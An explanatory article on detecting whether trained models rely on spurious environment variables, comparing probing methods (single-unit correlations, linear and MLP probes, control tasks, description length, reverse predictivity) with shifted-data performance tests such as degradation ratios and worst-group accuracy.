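# Testing whether a learned model relies on spurious environment variables: probes and performance tests

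## What does it mean for a model to rely on an environment variable?

A machine-learning model learns patterns from example data, which nearly always record more than the thing of interest. A photograph of a bird also shows where the bird stood. A chest X-ray may show a metal token particular to one hospital. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite a case in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia used such tokens instead of signs of disease. A model like that can score well while the environment stays the same and fail when it changes.

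Researchers test for this reliance in two ways. A probe is a statistic or a small predictor that reads a variable from a trained model's internal activity. A performance test measures how much the model's error grows when the environment changes. Their results can conflict for the same model, largely because they measure different things.

Most of the models discussed here have an encoder, which turns each input into a list of numbers called activations, and a later part, often a single layer, which turns the activations into an output. A system variable is a quantity in the data that the model's makers want it to represent or predict from. Any other quantity in the data is an environment variable. Which kind a quantity is depends on the model's purpose. For example, the landscape behind a bird is an environment variable for a model that classifies birds, but would be a system variable for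 one that classifies landscapes.

### A bird classifier and an oscillator

The standard example of an unwanted background is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which uses the same data, reports that 95% of waterbirds in the training pictures appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, while the test pictures split both kinds evenly between the two backgrounds. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. Here the kinds of birds and landscapes stay the same and only their pairing changes. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained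 network reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

The dynamical case comes from Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, who applied both kinds of test to the same models. An oscillator has position $s$, and a slow outside force $e$ pushes it:

$$\dot{s} = -\alpha_s s - \beta_s s^3 + \gamma e + \sigma_s \xi_s, \qquad \dot{e} = -\alpha_e e + \sigma_e \xi_e .$$

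Here $s$ is the system variable, which describes the oscillator, and $e$ is the environment variable, a force that acts on it. The first two terms pull $s$ back towards rest, $\gamma e$ is the push from the force, and the $\xi$ terms are random jolts. The force fades at the rate $\alpha_e$ while its own jolts renew it. The second equation does not contain $s$, so the oscillator does not affect the force. At the slowest rate Liu used, $\alpha_e = 0.01$, a jolt affects the force for about 100 time units; at the fastest, 0.3, for about three.

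### Four separate claims

Someone who says that a model "depends on its environment" may mean any of four things:

1. Encoding: an observer can recover the environment variable from the activations.
2. Reliance: the output changes when the variable changes and everything else stays fixed.
3. Spuriousness: the variable's link to the target holds in the training data but need not hold in use.
4. Harm: the variable causes the model to make more errors in use.

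People often slide from one claim to the next. Each can hold without the one that follows it.

A model can encode an environment variable without relying on it. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that a linear layer can read both the kind of bird and the kind of background from the activations of a pretrained image encoder. Kirichenko and colleagues took an ordinarily trained Waterbirds model, froze its encoder, and retrained only the last layer on a small set of pictures in which birds and backgrounds were balanced. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The model's reliance on the background had dropped sharply, but a probe for the background would have returned the same result before and after retraining, because the activations for any given picture had not changed. Izmailov,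 Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, extended the comparison to several image and text problems and found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from methods designed to resist spurious links.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example. Let a variable $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let a model choose the higher of two scores, the first always 0 and the second $Z - 2$. The second score is then $-2$ or $-1$, so the model always picks the first option, even though the scores reveal $Z$ exactly. A claim of reliance therefore has to name the output it is about, since here the scores depend on $Z$ but the chosen option does not. The same distinction applies to the oscillator if the coupling $\gamma$ is zero. A model that has to forecast both $s$ and $e$ will encode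 the force, but it does not need the force to forecast $s$.

With the coupling switched on, the force on the oscillator is an environment variable that a good forecaster of $s$ has to rely on, so it is not spurious. Over a short time step $\Delta$, the force shifts $s$ by about $\gamma e \Delta$, and a forecast that leaves out $e$ will miss by that amount. This link comes from the equation of motion, so it holds for weak and strong forces, during training and afterwards. Liu notes that models trained to predict $s$ alone still have this incentive to encode $e$, and treats the result as a shortfall from full recovery of the system. That judgement fits a researcher who wants to recover the oscillator's own laws from the activations, but encoding $e$ is the right behavior for a model used to forecast $s$.

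In Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues chose which birds to pair with which landscapes, and they could have chosen the opposite pairing. Relying on a spurious link like this is not always harmful. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer to reduce reliance on the background, average accuracy, weighted by the mix of pictures in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The shortcut had therefore added about four points on that mix. It becomes harmful when birds and landscapes are paired differently in use than in training, or when the rare combinations matter more than their number suggests.

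Something similar can happen in the oscillator. A long forecast of $s$ depends on how long the present force will last, which is a property of the surroundings during training, not of the push itself. After ten time units, an average of 37% of the force remains when $\alpha_e = 0.1$, but only 5% when $\alpha_e = 0.3$. Learning the slower rate doesn't hurt a model's forecasts until the rate changes.

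### Why prediction draws in slow surroundings

A classifier picks up the background because the background correlates with the label. Models that learn by predicting the future have another reason to pick it up, which doesn't depend on labels.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a common design for models that learn from video. Its encoder turns each frame into a vector of activations, and a predictor estimates the next frame's vector from the current one and, in versions built for control, the action taken. Training reduces the squared distance between this estimate and the encoder's vector for the next frame. Because the comparison uses vectors rather than pixels, the encoder shapes the target as well as the input, and training can lower the error either by improving the predictor or by removing from the vectors whatever is hard to predict. If the encoder removes everything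 that distinguishes the frames, they all get the same vector and the error is zero. Designers prevent this collapse with a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective that makes the vectors vary across examples. But a background that stays fixed within each video and differs between videos satisfies both terms, because it is perfectly predictable and still varies across examples.

Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, reduce the point to a line of algebra. Write the vector at time $t$ as $Z_t = \alpha_s S + \alpha_d D_t$, where $S$ is static content and $D_t$ is content that changes, and let the predictor merely copy the present vector. The error is then

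$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Z_{t+1} - Z_t \rVert^2 = \alpha_d^2 \, \mathbb{E}\lVert D_{t+1} - D_t \rVert^2 .$$

The static content cancels out. The error falls as $\alpha_d$ shrinks and reaches zero when only static content is left. Slowly changing surroundings are close to static ones in this respect. In the oscillator, a fraction $1 - e^{-2\alpha_e}$ of the outside force's variance is unpredictable one time unit ahead, which is 2% at the slowest rate and 45% at the fastest.

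Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, demonstrated the effect with a moving dot. They trained models on a million short videos of a dot in a square, with the dot's displacement at each step as the action. They overlaid the videos with noise, made of either random pixels or photographs, that either changed every frame or stayed fixed within each video and changed between videos. They then froze each model and fitted a linear probe for the dot's position. For two versions of JEPA, the probe recovered the position well when the noise changed every frame but failed when it was fixed, even after separate tuning for each noise level. For a model trained to reconstruct the pixels, the probe still worked with fixed noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

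A further experiment used three dots: one that the actions controlled, one that moved at random and one that stood still. For one version of JEPA, the probe's error was 0.066 on the still dot and 0.277 on the controlled dot. An untrained network with random weights gave an error of 0.235 on the controlled dot, so training had not made that dot easier to read.

Sobal and colleagues explained the failure by describing a bad solution. If the encoder copies the static noise and the predictor changes nothing, the prediction error is zero, and the noise differs enough between videos to satisfy the regulariser. This shows that the bad solution exists, but not whether the training objective favours it. Zhang, Terver and colleagues addressed that question in *H-JEPA* (October 2026), with an argument that no longer depends on Gaussian noise or on a particular form of encoder.

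They divide what a video shows into three parts. The background is constant within an episode, varies across episodes and is visible in any single frame. The foreground is what the agent controls. Distractors, such as passers-by or shadows, move unpredictably and independently of the agent's actions. The first step of their argument concerns regularisers that, like the usual ones, depend only on the overall distribution of the vectors and not on their order in time. If backgrounds vary richly enough, some function of the background alone produces the distribution that the regulariser favours. Its output is constant within each episode, so copying the current vector predicts the next one perfectly, and both terms of the objective are at their minimum.

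The second step puts a lower bound on the prediction error. Even complete knowledge of the present state and action is not enough to predict fresh randomness, such as a slip at the moment of contact, so an encoder's error can never be smaller than the variance this randomness causes in its next vector. This bound is zero if the vector holds only background, but above zero if it holds distractors or foreground that chance disturbs. An encoder that keeps the background and discards the rest is therefore an optimum of the objective. This state is called slow-feature collapse.

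Besides collapsing to a background-only vector, an encoder can reach zero error by representing foreground content that the present state and action fully determine, such as the pose of an arm under exact control. The theorem does not determine which optimum training will find. In experiments on DROID, a collection of real robot videos from many different scenes, training found the collapsed one. In all fifteen runs that relied on the regulariser alone, the predictions almost stopped depending on the robot's actions. Adding a term that required the encoder to keep enough information to recover those actions prevented the collapse. In theory, the collapse should also not occur if every episode shares one background, because a background-only vector then never varies and the regulariser excludes it. Models did train without the extra term on the simulated tasks, which had a fixed camera and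 scene.

Distractors that move predictably are an exception. A clock or a fan moves, but no new randomness enters its motion, and nothing in the proof distinguishes it from the wall behind it. Slowness therefore matters only because it makes a distractor predictable. This also explains the moving dot example, where static noise is trivial to predict, but noise that changes at every frame is unpredictable, so training removes it.

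Some models lose more of this information than others. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, trained a JEPA on the video game Pong and measured probe error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. With default settings, the error was 0.003 for the slowly changing scoreboard and 0.999 for the ball. A search over settings reduced the ball's error to 0.163, so part of the failure was due to poor tuning, but in two other games some moving objects stayed unreadable after the same search. Zhao and colleagues studied robot models that also learned from the correct actions. The share of activation variance due to change over time shrank during training, yet a linear probe still accounted for 89% of the variance in the velocity of the robot's hand on a standard benchmark.

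In *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube. When they gave each episode its own background picture and left the arm, cube and physics unchanged, the success rate of a planner that used the model fell from 74% to 52%. Unlike in Waterbirds, the planner need not follow the background for this harm to occur, because the background takes up capacity in the activations needed to represent the cube's position. A variable can therefore reduce performance by being encoded, even without evidence that the output relies on it and without any distribution shift.

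### Which claims the two tests address

A probe tests whether a model's activations encode an environment variable, but this alone does not show that the model relies on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, points out that activations may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the further step needed to show reliance: removing or altering the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

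A performance test measures harm under the shift the tester has chosen. If the two sets of test data differ only in the environment variable, the tester can also infer reliance from extra error on one of them. Kirichenko and colleagues came close to this by placing the birds from Waterbirds on plain grey backgrounds. The same model scored 73.8% on the worst combination with the original backgrounds and 93.7% without them. Finding no extra error is weaker evidence about reliance, because the model may rely on a variable whose link to the target survived the shift, as the force's push on the oscillator would.

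Whether a link is spurious depends on where the data came from and where the model will be used. Neither a probe nor a performance test can settle this, so someone has to know beforehand, for example, that an experimenter chose the landscapes or that the force belongs in the equation of motion.

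## How do probes measure an environment variable inside a model?

To probe a trained model, a researcher freezes its weights and runs it on an audit set, a collection of inputs with known values of the environment variable. For each input $i$, the researcher records a vector of activations $h_i$ and the known value $e_i$, such as the force on the oscillator or the kind of landscape in a photograph. Probes differ in how they score the relation between $h_i$ and $e_i$. Simple probes score one activation at a time and can miss a variable that many activations carry jointly, while flexible probes can recover almost anything, so it is hard to know whether the score reflects the model or the probe.

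### Correlation with single units

Each entry of the activation vector belongs to one unit of the layer. The simplest statistic is the Pearson correlation between unit $j$ and the variable across the audit set:

$$r(h_j, e) = \frac{\sum_i (h_{ij} - \bar h_j)(e_i - \bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_{ij} - \bar h_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2}} .$$

The correlation between a unit's activation and the variable runs from $-1$ to 1. Its square is the fraction of the variable's variance that a straight-line prediction from that unit accounts for, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 81% of the variance. A correlation near zero rules out only a straight-line relation. For example, a unit that responds equally to pushes from the left and right could track the size of the force exactly and still have almost no correlation with the signed force, which is positive in one direction and negative in the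 other.

A researcher can summarise a whole layer by taking the largest absolute correlation over its units. Liu did this for the oscillator models, which were small recurrent networks (networks that update their activations at each step of a sequence) with 32 units each. Liu took each model's final activations for 200 new trajectories and found the largest absolute correlation with the force $e$ and the largest with the position $s$. If the correlation with the force was higher, Liu classed the model as environment-dominant.

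The largest correlation between any single unit and the force can miss information spread across units. Suppose that each of 32 units holds the force plus independent noise that has nine times the force's variance. Each unit then has a correlation of only about 0.32 with the force, but the average of the units has a correlation of 0.88. The largest correlation also tends to rise by chance as the number of units increases. With 200 trajectories, it would typically be about 0.16 for 32 independent units that carry no information about the force.

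### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe uses all the units at once. It predicts $\hat e = w \cdot h + b$, and the usual way to fit it is ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (e_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The second term penalises large weights, which helps to stop the probe from fitting noise. The researcher then scores the probe on examples held out from the fitting:

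$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (e_i - \hat e_i)^2}{\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2} .$$

A probe scores 1 if it predicts perfectly, 0 if it does as well as always guessing the average, and below 0 if it does worse. For a variable with categories, such as land or water, the score is accuracy, which means little unless compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common category.

A high score means that a linear layer could recover the variable from these activations, at least on data like the audit set. The variable may still be present when the score is low, because *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the presence of information from its linear decodability. Whether a linear probe can decode a variable can depend on how the researcher represents it. For example, an angle in degrees jumps from 360 to 0 while the object hardly moves, and no linear probe can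 reproduce that jump. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) therefore trained its probes to predict the angle's cosine and sine, then computed the angle from them.

The penalty $\lambda$ also affects which direction a probe finds. When units are correlated, many weight vectors predict the variable almost equally well, but the rest of the network uses only some of their directions. According to *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted without a penalty tend to find directions that fail when a researcher intervenes on them. The paper recommends choosing $\lambda$ by the success of such interventions rather than by decoding accuracy.

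A nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or two hidden layers. Its improvement over the linear probe's score indicates how much information about the variable the activations hold in a form that a linear layer cannot read. But a flexible probe may also learn to compute the variable from other information in the activations, and researchers disagree about whether this is a problem.

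Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that it is not. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the variable. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on it,

$$I(e; h) \ge H(e) - H_q(e \mid h),$$

where $H(e)$ is the uncertainty about the variable beforehand and $H_q$ is the average number of bits that the probe's predictions leave unexplained. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view one should always use the best probe available, whatever its size.

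The same paper contains the strongest reason for not measuring only how much information the activations hold. Processing cannot add information, so activations never hold more about a variable than the raw input does, and they hold exactly as much if every input gets its own distinct activations. The activations of a trained encoder, those of an untrained one and the original pixels could then all contain the same amount of information about the background. Training changes how easily a later computation can extract that information, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a more formal definition of this ease of extraction. For a spurious background, ease of extraction is the quantity that matters, because the layers after the encoder have limited capacity. A sensible choice is therefore a probe about as powerful as those layers, which for many classifiers means a linear one.

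### Sensitivity of the encoder's output

The statistics so far describe how activations and the variable go together in the audit set. Another approach is to change the variable and see whether the activations move. Liu did this in a separate experiment with simpler, linear systems, where an encoder $\phi$ turned $s$ and $e$ into a single number. The score was

$$f = \frac{|\partial \phi / \partial s|}{|\partial \phi / \partial s| + |\partial \phi / \partial e|} .$$

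Liu estimated the derivatives at 1,000 test points per encoder by shifting $s$ up and down by 0.0001 with $e$ held fixed, dividing the change in the output by the change in $s$, and then doing the same for $e$. The score is 1 for an encoder that responds only to the system and 0 for one that responds only to the environment. The mean score over 2,695 trained encoders was 0.49, and only 2.5% scored above 0.70.

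Liu's mean score of 0.49 is hard to interpret without a baseline. An untrained network has an expected score of 0.5, by symmetry, if its weights for the two inputs are drawn from the same distribution. Liu gives no scores for untrained encoders, so the mean does not show that training made them more sensitive to the environment. The score also depends on the units of the two variables. At one setting in Liu's supplement, with no coupling between the variables, $e$ has 48 times the variance of $s$. A linear encoder with equal weights on both would score exactly 0.5 there, although 98% of the variation in its output would come from the environment. Multiplying each derivative by the standard deviation of its variable would remove the dependence on units.

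Sensitivity is better evidence of reliance than decodability is, because it holds everything else fixed. If an encoder responded only to the oscillator's position, its output would still correlate with the force, since the force moves the oscillator, but its derivative with respect to the force would be zero. However, this derivative is measured at the encoder's output, and later layers may not use that information. Testing reliance would require the derivative of the model's final output. Measuring sensitivity also requires changing the variable alone. This is easy when $e$ is one of two input numbers, but changing the landscape behind a bird requires an edited or specially rendered picture.

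### Controls that give a score meaning

An $R^2$ of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what the same probe scores where there is little or nothing to find. The simplest control is to shuffle the variable's values among the training examples and fit the probe again. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) did this with language models, and the shuffled probes stayed near chance. The study also fitted probes to the words of the input text, without using the model. For some models and layers, probes on the activations had no clear advantage over the text probes, so a raw-input control can expose a problem that shuffling misses.

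Shuffling all the labels can also be too weak a control. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting a hidden state from one run of a language model into another would work. Transplants from early in the chain of reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The study therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still separated successes from failures better than those trained on shuffled labels, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 in two models, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. For Waterbirds, the equivalent control would shuffle background labels only among birds of the same kind.

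Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe could learn by memorising. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used it wherever the word appeared. These random tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

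A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on a control task with random tags, while an MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The MLP's extra capacity added 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the control. Comparing layers by selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, could also reverse their ranking. ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second, but the second was 5.4 points more selective.

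An audit of environment variables can use the same design. Suppose a set of X-rays contains several images of each patient, and each patient's images all come from one scanner. A probe trained to predict the scanner might only be recognising patients. If the researcher gives each patient a random label and the probe learns those labels equally well, its success on scanners is no evidence that the model encodes the scanner itself. Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the answer, because the two are the same in terms of information. But a researcher who wants to know which variables later layers can easily use still needs that distinction.

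Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, build the effort of learning into the score. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit them. In the version called the online code, the sender divides the examples into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$. The first block, with $n_1$ examples, costs the full price of $K$ equally likely categories. Both sides then fit a probe to everything sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block:

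$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{m} \, \sum_{i \in B_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(e_i \mid h_i)},$$

where $q_b(e_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that the probe fitted to the earlier blocks gives to the correct label.

If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe learns it from a few examples and the remaining blocks take few bits to encode. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, accuracy was higher for Hewitt and Liang's random tags than for real parts of speech, 96.3% against 93.7%, but the random tags needed a longer code, as they should, at 302 kilobits against 173. Description length also separated trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy did. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above the embedding layer with random ones, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

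### A worked protocol: IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, combined several of these steps on two world models, which learn to predict the next frames of a video game. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND produces the next frame by removing noise from an image. The protocol for the game Breakout was as follows:

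1. Run the frozen model on 10,000 frames and save the activations of every layer.
2. Read the true positions of ball and paddle, and the score, from the game's memory.
3. For each layer and variable, fit a ridge probe with $\lambda = 1$ and an MLP probe with two hidden layers.
4. Score both by five-fold cross-validation: fit on four fifths of the frames, test on the rest, and rotate until every fifth has been the test set.
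5. Repeat with raw pixels, with a randomly initialised model and with shuffled labels.

The table gives the $R^2$ at the best layer.

| Source of the features | Ball, horizontal | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
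| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

For a model meant to track the ball and paddle, the score display is an environment variable. Both models appear to encode it perfectly, but so do the raw pixels, so the result shows that the models kept this information but not that training made it easier to read. For the ball, however, a linear probe failed on the pixels and succeeded on the activations. Most of that gain came from the component of IRIS that compresses single frames, which already reached 0.83. The transformer raised this only to 0.85.

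Fitting both kinds of probe was also useful. At one late stage of DIAMOND, the linear probe scored $-0.27$ for the ball and the MLP scored 0.91, so the linear probe alone would have suggested that the stage no longer held information about the ball. The controls are less convincing, because scores far below zero do not establish that a random model holds no usable information. Such scores mean that the probes fitted patterns that did not carry over to the test frames, and a heavier penalty would have brought the scores close to zero.

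Zhang then moved the activations of IRIS along the probe's direction, $h' = h + \alpha \hat w$, and measured how far the predictions changed. The correlation between the size of the shift and the size of the change was 0.97 for both ball and paddle. But larger shifts along almost any direction would probably change the output more, and Zhang does not report a comparison with random directions. A shift can also produce activations that no real frame would cause. Interchange interventions reduce this risk by copying activations from another real input.

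### Decoding variables from random features

Untrained encoders can do far better than Zhang's. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why with a classical result about random features, which are fixed nonlinear functions with randomly drawn parameters. Many smooth variables are equal to some weighted average over all the functions one might draw. A linear probe on $d$ random features can imitate this average with a finite sample, and like any sample average it improves with size. For $k$ variables, the expected squared error is at most

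$$\frac{k K^2 R^2}{d},$$

where $K$ limits the size of the features and $R$ measures how hard the variables are to express with them. With enough units, linear decodability requires no learning by the encoder at all.

One simulation measured how wide a random network must be before a linear probe can recover hidden variables from its features. Two hidden numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, varied between $-1$ and 1. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions scrambled them, and a network with two layers of weights turned the result into features. With random weights, the probe's $R^2$ for the hidden numbers rose with the network's width and came close to 1 at a width of about 100. At that width, the probe scored about as well on the random network as on one trained to output the two numbers. Many encoders have several hundred units per layer, so the layer's size alone may explain a high probe score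 for an environment variable.

### Reverse predictivity

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also run the regression backwards. An ordinary, forward probe predicts the variables from the features. Reverse predictivity measures how much of the features' variance a linear function of the variables can predict:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert f - W_{\text{rev}}\, z - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert f - \mathbb{E} f \rVert^2},$$

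where $f$ is the feature vector, $z$ holds the variables, and $W_{\text{rev}}$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting weights and constant. Suppose that two features hold two variables exactly and 98 others, equally variable, hold unrelated material. The forward $R^2$ is 1, because a probe can pick out the right two, but the reverse $R^2$ is only 0.02.

In the simulation, networks of width 1,024 had a forward $R^2$ of 1.00 whether or not they were trained with weight decay, which favours small weights. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it. A network with random weights levelled off at about 0.2. The proposed explanation is that reading a variable from a direction in which the features barely vary takes large weights, so weight decay pushes the variable into the directions in which they vary most.

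Reverse scores are limited because $r$ independent variables can account for variance in at most $r$ directions of the features. Their maximum is the share of variance in the $r$ most variable directions, so Kutluozen and colleagues report results as a fraction of that maximum.

They then tested pretrained vision models on drawn scenes with four people and two animals, whose positions gave twelve variables. For DINOv3, a model trained on images without labels, the forward $R^2$ was 0.88, against 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Much of that gap came from the probe, because its fixed ridge penalty restricted the random features more, as they had far less variance. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the random network's score to 0.66 and the pretrained one's only to 0.91. The reverse scores, 0.18 and 0.02, hardly changed. In one of the two drawing styles, they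 were 35% and 5% of the ceiling.

On these scenes, all six pretrained transformers had higher reverse scores than the same models with random weights. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, the two pretrained models tested reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, against 7% to 11% for random weights. The variables therefore explained more of the variance in the features after pretraining, though they still left most of it unexplained. The share they explained did not always increase with model size. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3, the forward score rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the reverse score fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

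On some simpler images, the untrained encoder scored higher than the trained one. For plain shapes on a blank background, DINOv3's reverse score was 0.09, against 0.61 with random weights. An untrained encoder's output can stay close to its input, and in these images the object's position, size and colour account for much of the variation between pixels. Changing how the variables were written as numbers also reversed the comparison for two of six pairs of model and dataset.

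Reverse predictivity estimates how much of the encoder's variation an environment variable accounts for, which a forward probe cannot do. It does not measure how much the model relies on that variable, because a model's final layer could use information about the background even if it accounts for little of the variation. In the simulation, a linear readout recovered both numbers from random features, even though the numbers accounted for only a fifth of the features' variance.

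### When the measurement changes the model

All these methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Some researchers instead fine-tune the model (train it further) to predict the variable, and take success as a sign that it already had the information. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that this approach can overstate or understate how much information the model had before fine-tuning.

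One of their models was a transformer that had learned to predict planetary orbits. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, a linear probe on its frozen activations predicted the gravitational force with a correlation of 0.91. The same probe on the raw inputs reached 0.45, so the model had made the force easier to read. After the researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights to predict the force, the correlation on the same tests was 0.05. The strongest correlations of single units with speed and distance had fallen by about 0.15, while those with mass had not changed. The fine-tuning data contained only one value for the star's mass, while the original training data covered a wide range. A fine-tuned model's failure is therefore poor evidence that the original lacked the information. The experiment does not show that fine-tuning always erases such information, because the narrow data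 is probably part of the cause.

The opposite happened with simulated supernovae. The original models predicted the explosions badly, and linear probes for the total internal energy had errors of about 140%, with correlations no higher than about 0.2. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18% and raised the correlation to 0.71. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network learned the energy during fine-tuning, because probes on the frozen activations had predicted it so poorly. A researcher who fine-tunes an X-ray classifier to name the hospital each image came from could mistake information learned during fine-tuning for information the original model already had.

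Even when the model is frozen, a high-capacity probe can compute a variable itself and make it seem that the model already represents it. This did not happen in the orbit experiment, where an MLP probe reached a correlation of 0.88, slightly below the linear probe's 0.91. In the early layers, however, only the MLP could read the force well. The linear probe caught up in deeper layers and did best at the tenth block. An MLP's success in an early layer may mean that the layer contains the information needed to compute a variable, which the model itself computes only later, or never.

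## How does a test on shifted data reveal reliance?

A performance test compares a trained model's errors on ordinary test data with its errors on a shifted test set, in which the environment variable or its link to the target differs from training. Extra error on the shifted set reveals that the model relies on the environment variable if the shift leaves the target and all other inputs unchanged. How much it reveals depends on the measure and the kind of shift.

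### Measuring the damage

For a model that predicts a number, the usual measure is the degradation ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{mean squared error on the shifted test set}}{\text{mean squared error on ordinary test data}} .$$

Liu computed this ratio for each oscillator model. The models trained to forecast both position and force had a median ratio of 1.82, or 82% more squared error after the shift.

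Testers often report a classifier's accuracy gap, which is its accuracy on ordinary data minus its accuracy on shifted data. *Noise or Signal* (2020), a study of image backgrounds, measures this gap on two sets of edited photographs. Each object is pasted onto a background typical of its class in one set and onto a random background in the other. Flaws left by the editing should lower accuracy on both sets and largely cancel out. The gap ranged from 6.0 to 22.0 percentage points.

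The gap and the ratio can rank models differently. In that study, one classifier's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 56.1%, a gap of 13.6 points, and another's fell from 91.0% to 78.0%, a gap of 13.0 points. But the first model's error rate grew by a factor of 1.4 and the second's by a factor of 2.4, because the second made fewer errors to begin with.

Worst-group accuracy looks for damage that an average conceals. A group is one label combined with one value of the environment variable, such as waterbirds on land, and the measure is the lowest accuracy over all groups:

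$$\min_{(y,a)} \Pr(\hat y = y \mid \text{label } y,\ \text{environment } a) .$$

In *SAGE* (2026), an ordinarily trained model averaged 95.5% accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, but only 44.6% on its worst group. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging over varied shifted examples can also make harmful spurious correlations look harmless.

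A low score on one group does not prove reliance, since the birds in that group may be harder to recognise. The comparison is cleaner if the same birds appear on every background.

A tester who has no shifted data can split the ordinary test data instead. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, did this for models that find the answer to a question in a passage of text. Such models may, for example, favour phrases that stand close to words from the question. For each known shortcut, the researchers divided the test examples into those that the shortcut solves and those that it does not, measured accuracy on both parts, and computed the relative drop:

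$$\frac{A_{\text{solvable}} - A_{\text{unsolvable}}}{A_{\text{solvable}}} .$$

For a large model trained on the standard dataset SQuAD, the drop averaged 3.2% across the shortcuts. The split tests for one named shortcut, whereas a test set collected elsewhere may contain the same shortcut as the training data. But the split has the same weakness as worst-group accuracy, because questions that a shortcut cannot solve may also be harder for a model that does not use it.

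### Choosing the shift

The simplest shift breaks the variable's link to the target, as the random backgrounds in *Noise or Signal* do. The background still varies but no longer predicts the label, so the gap measures how much of the model's accuracy came from the link.

A tester can also weaken the match between object and background gradually. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects from the image collection ImageNet onto 1,137 backgrounds from which the original object had been removed. They ranked each pairing by how far the object's class lies from the background's original class, using distances between classes in the final layers of ten classifiers. Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models tested, by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairings to the least similar. The trend remained after statistical controls for the object's size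 and position. Accuracy rose with distance on some backgrounds, more often scenes of human life than of nature, so the overall decline averages over opposite effects.

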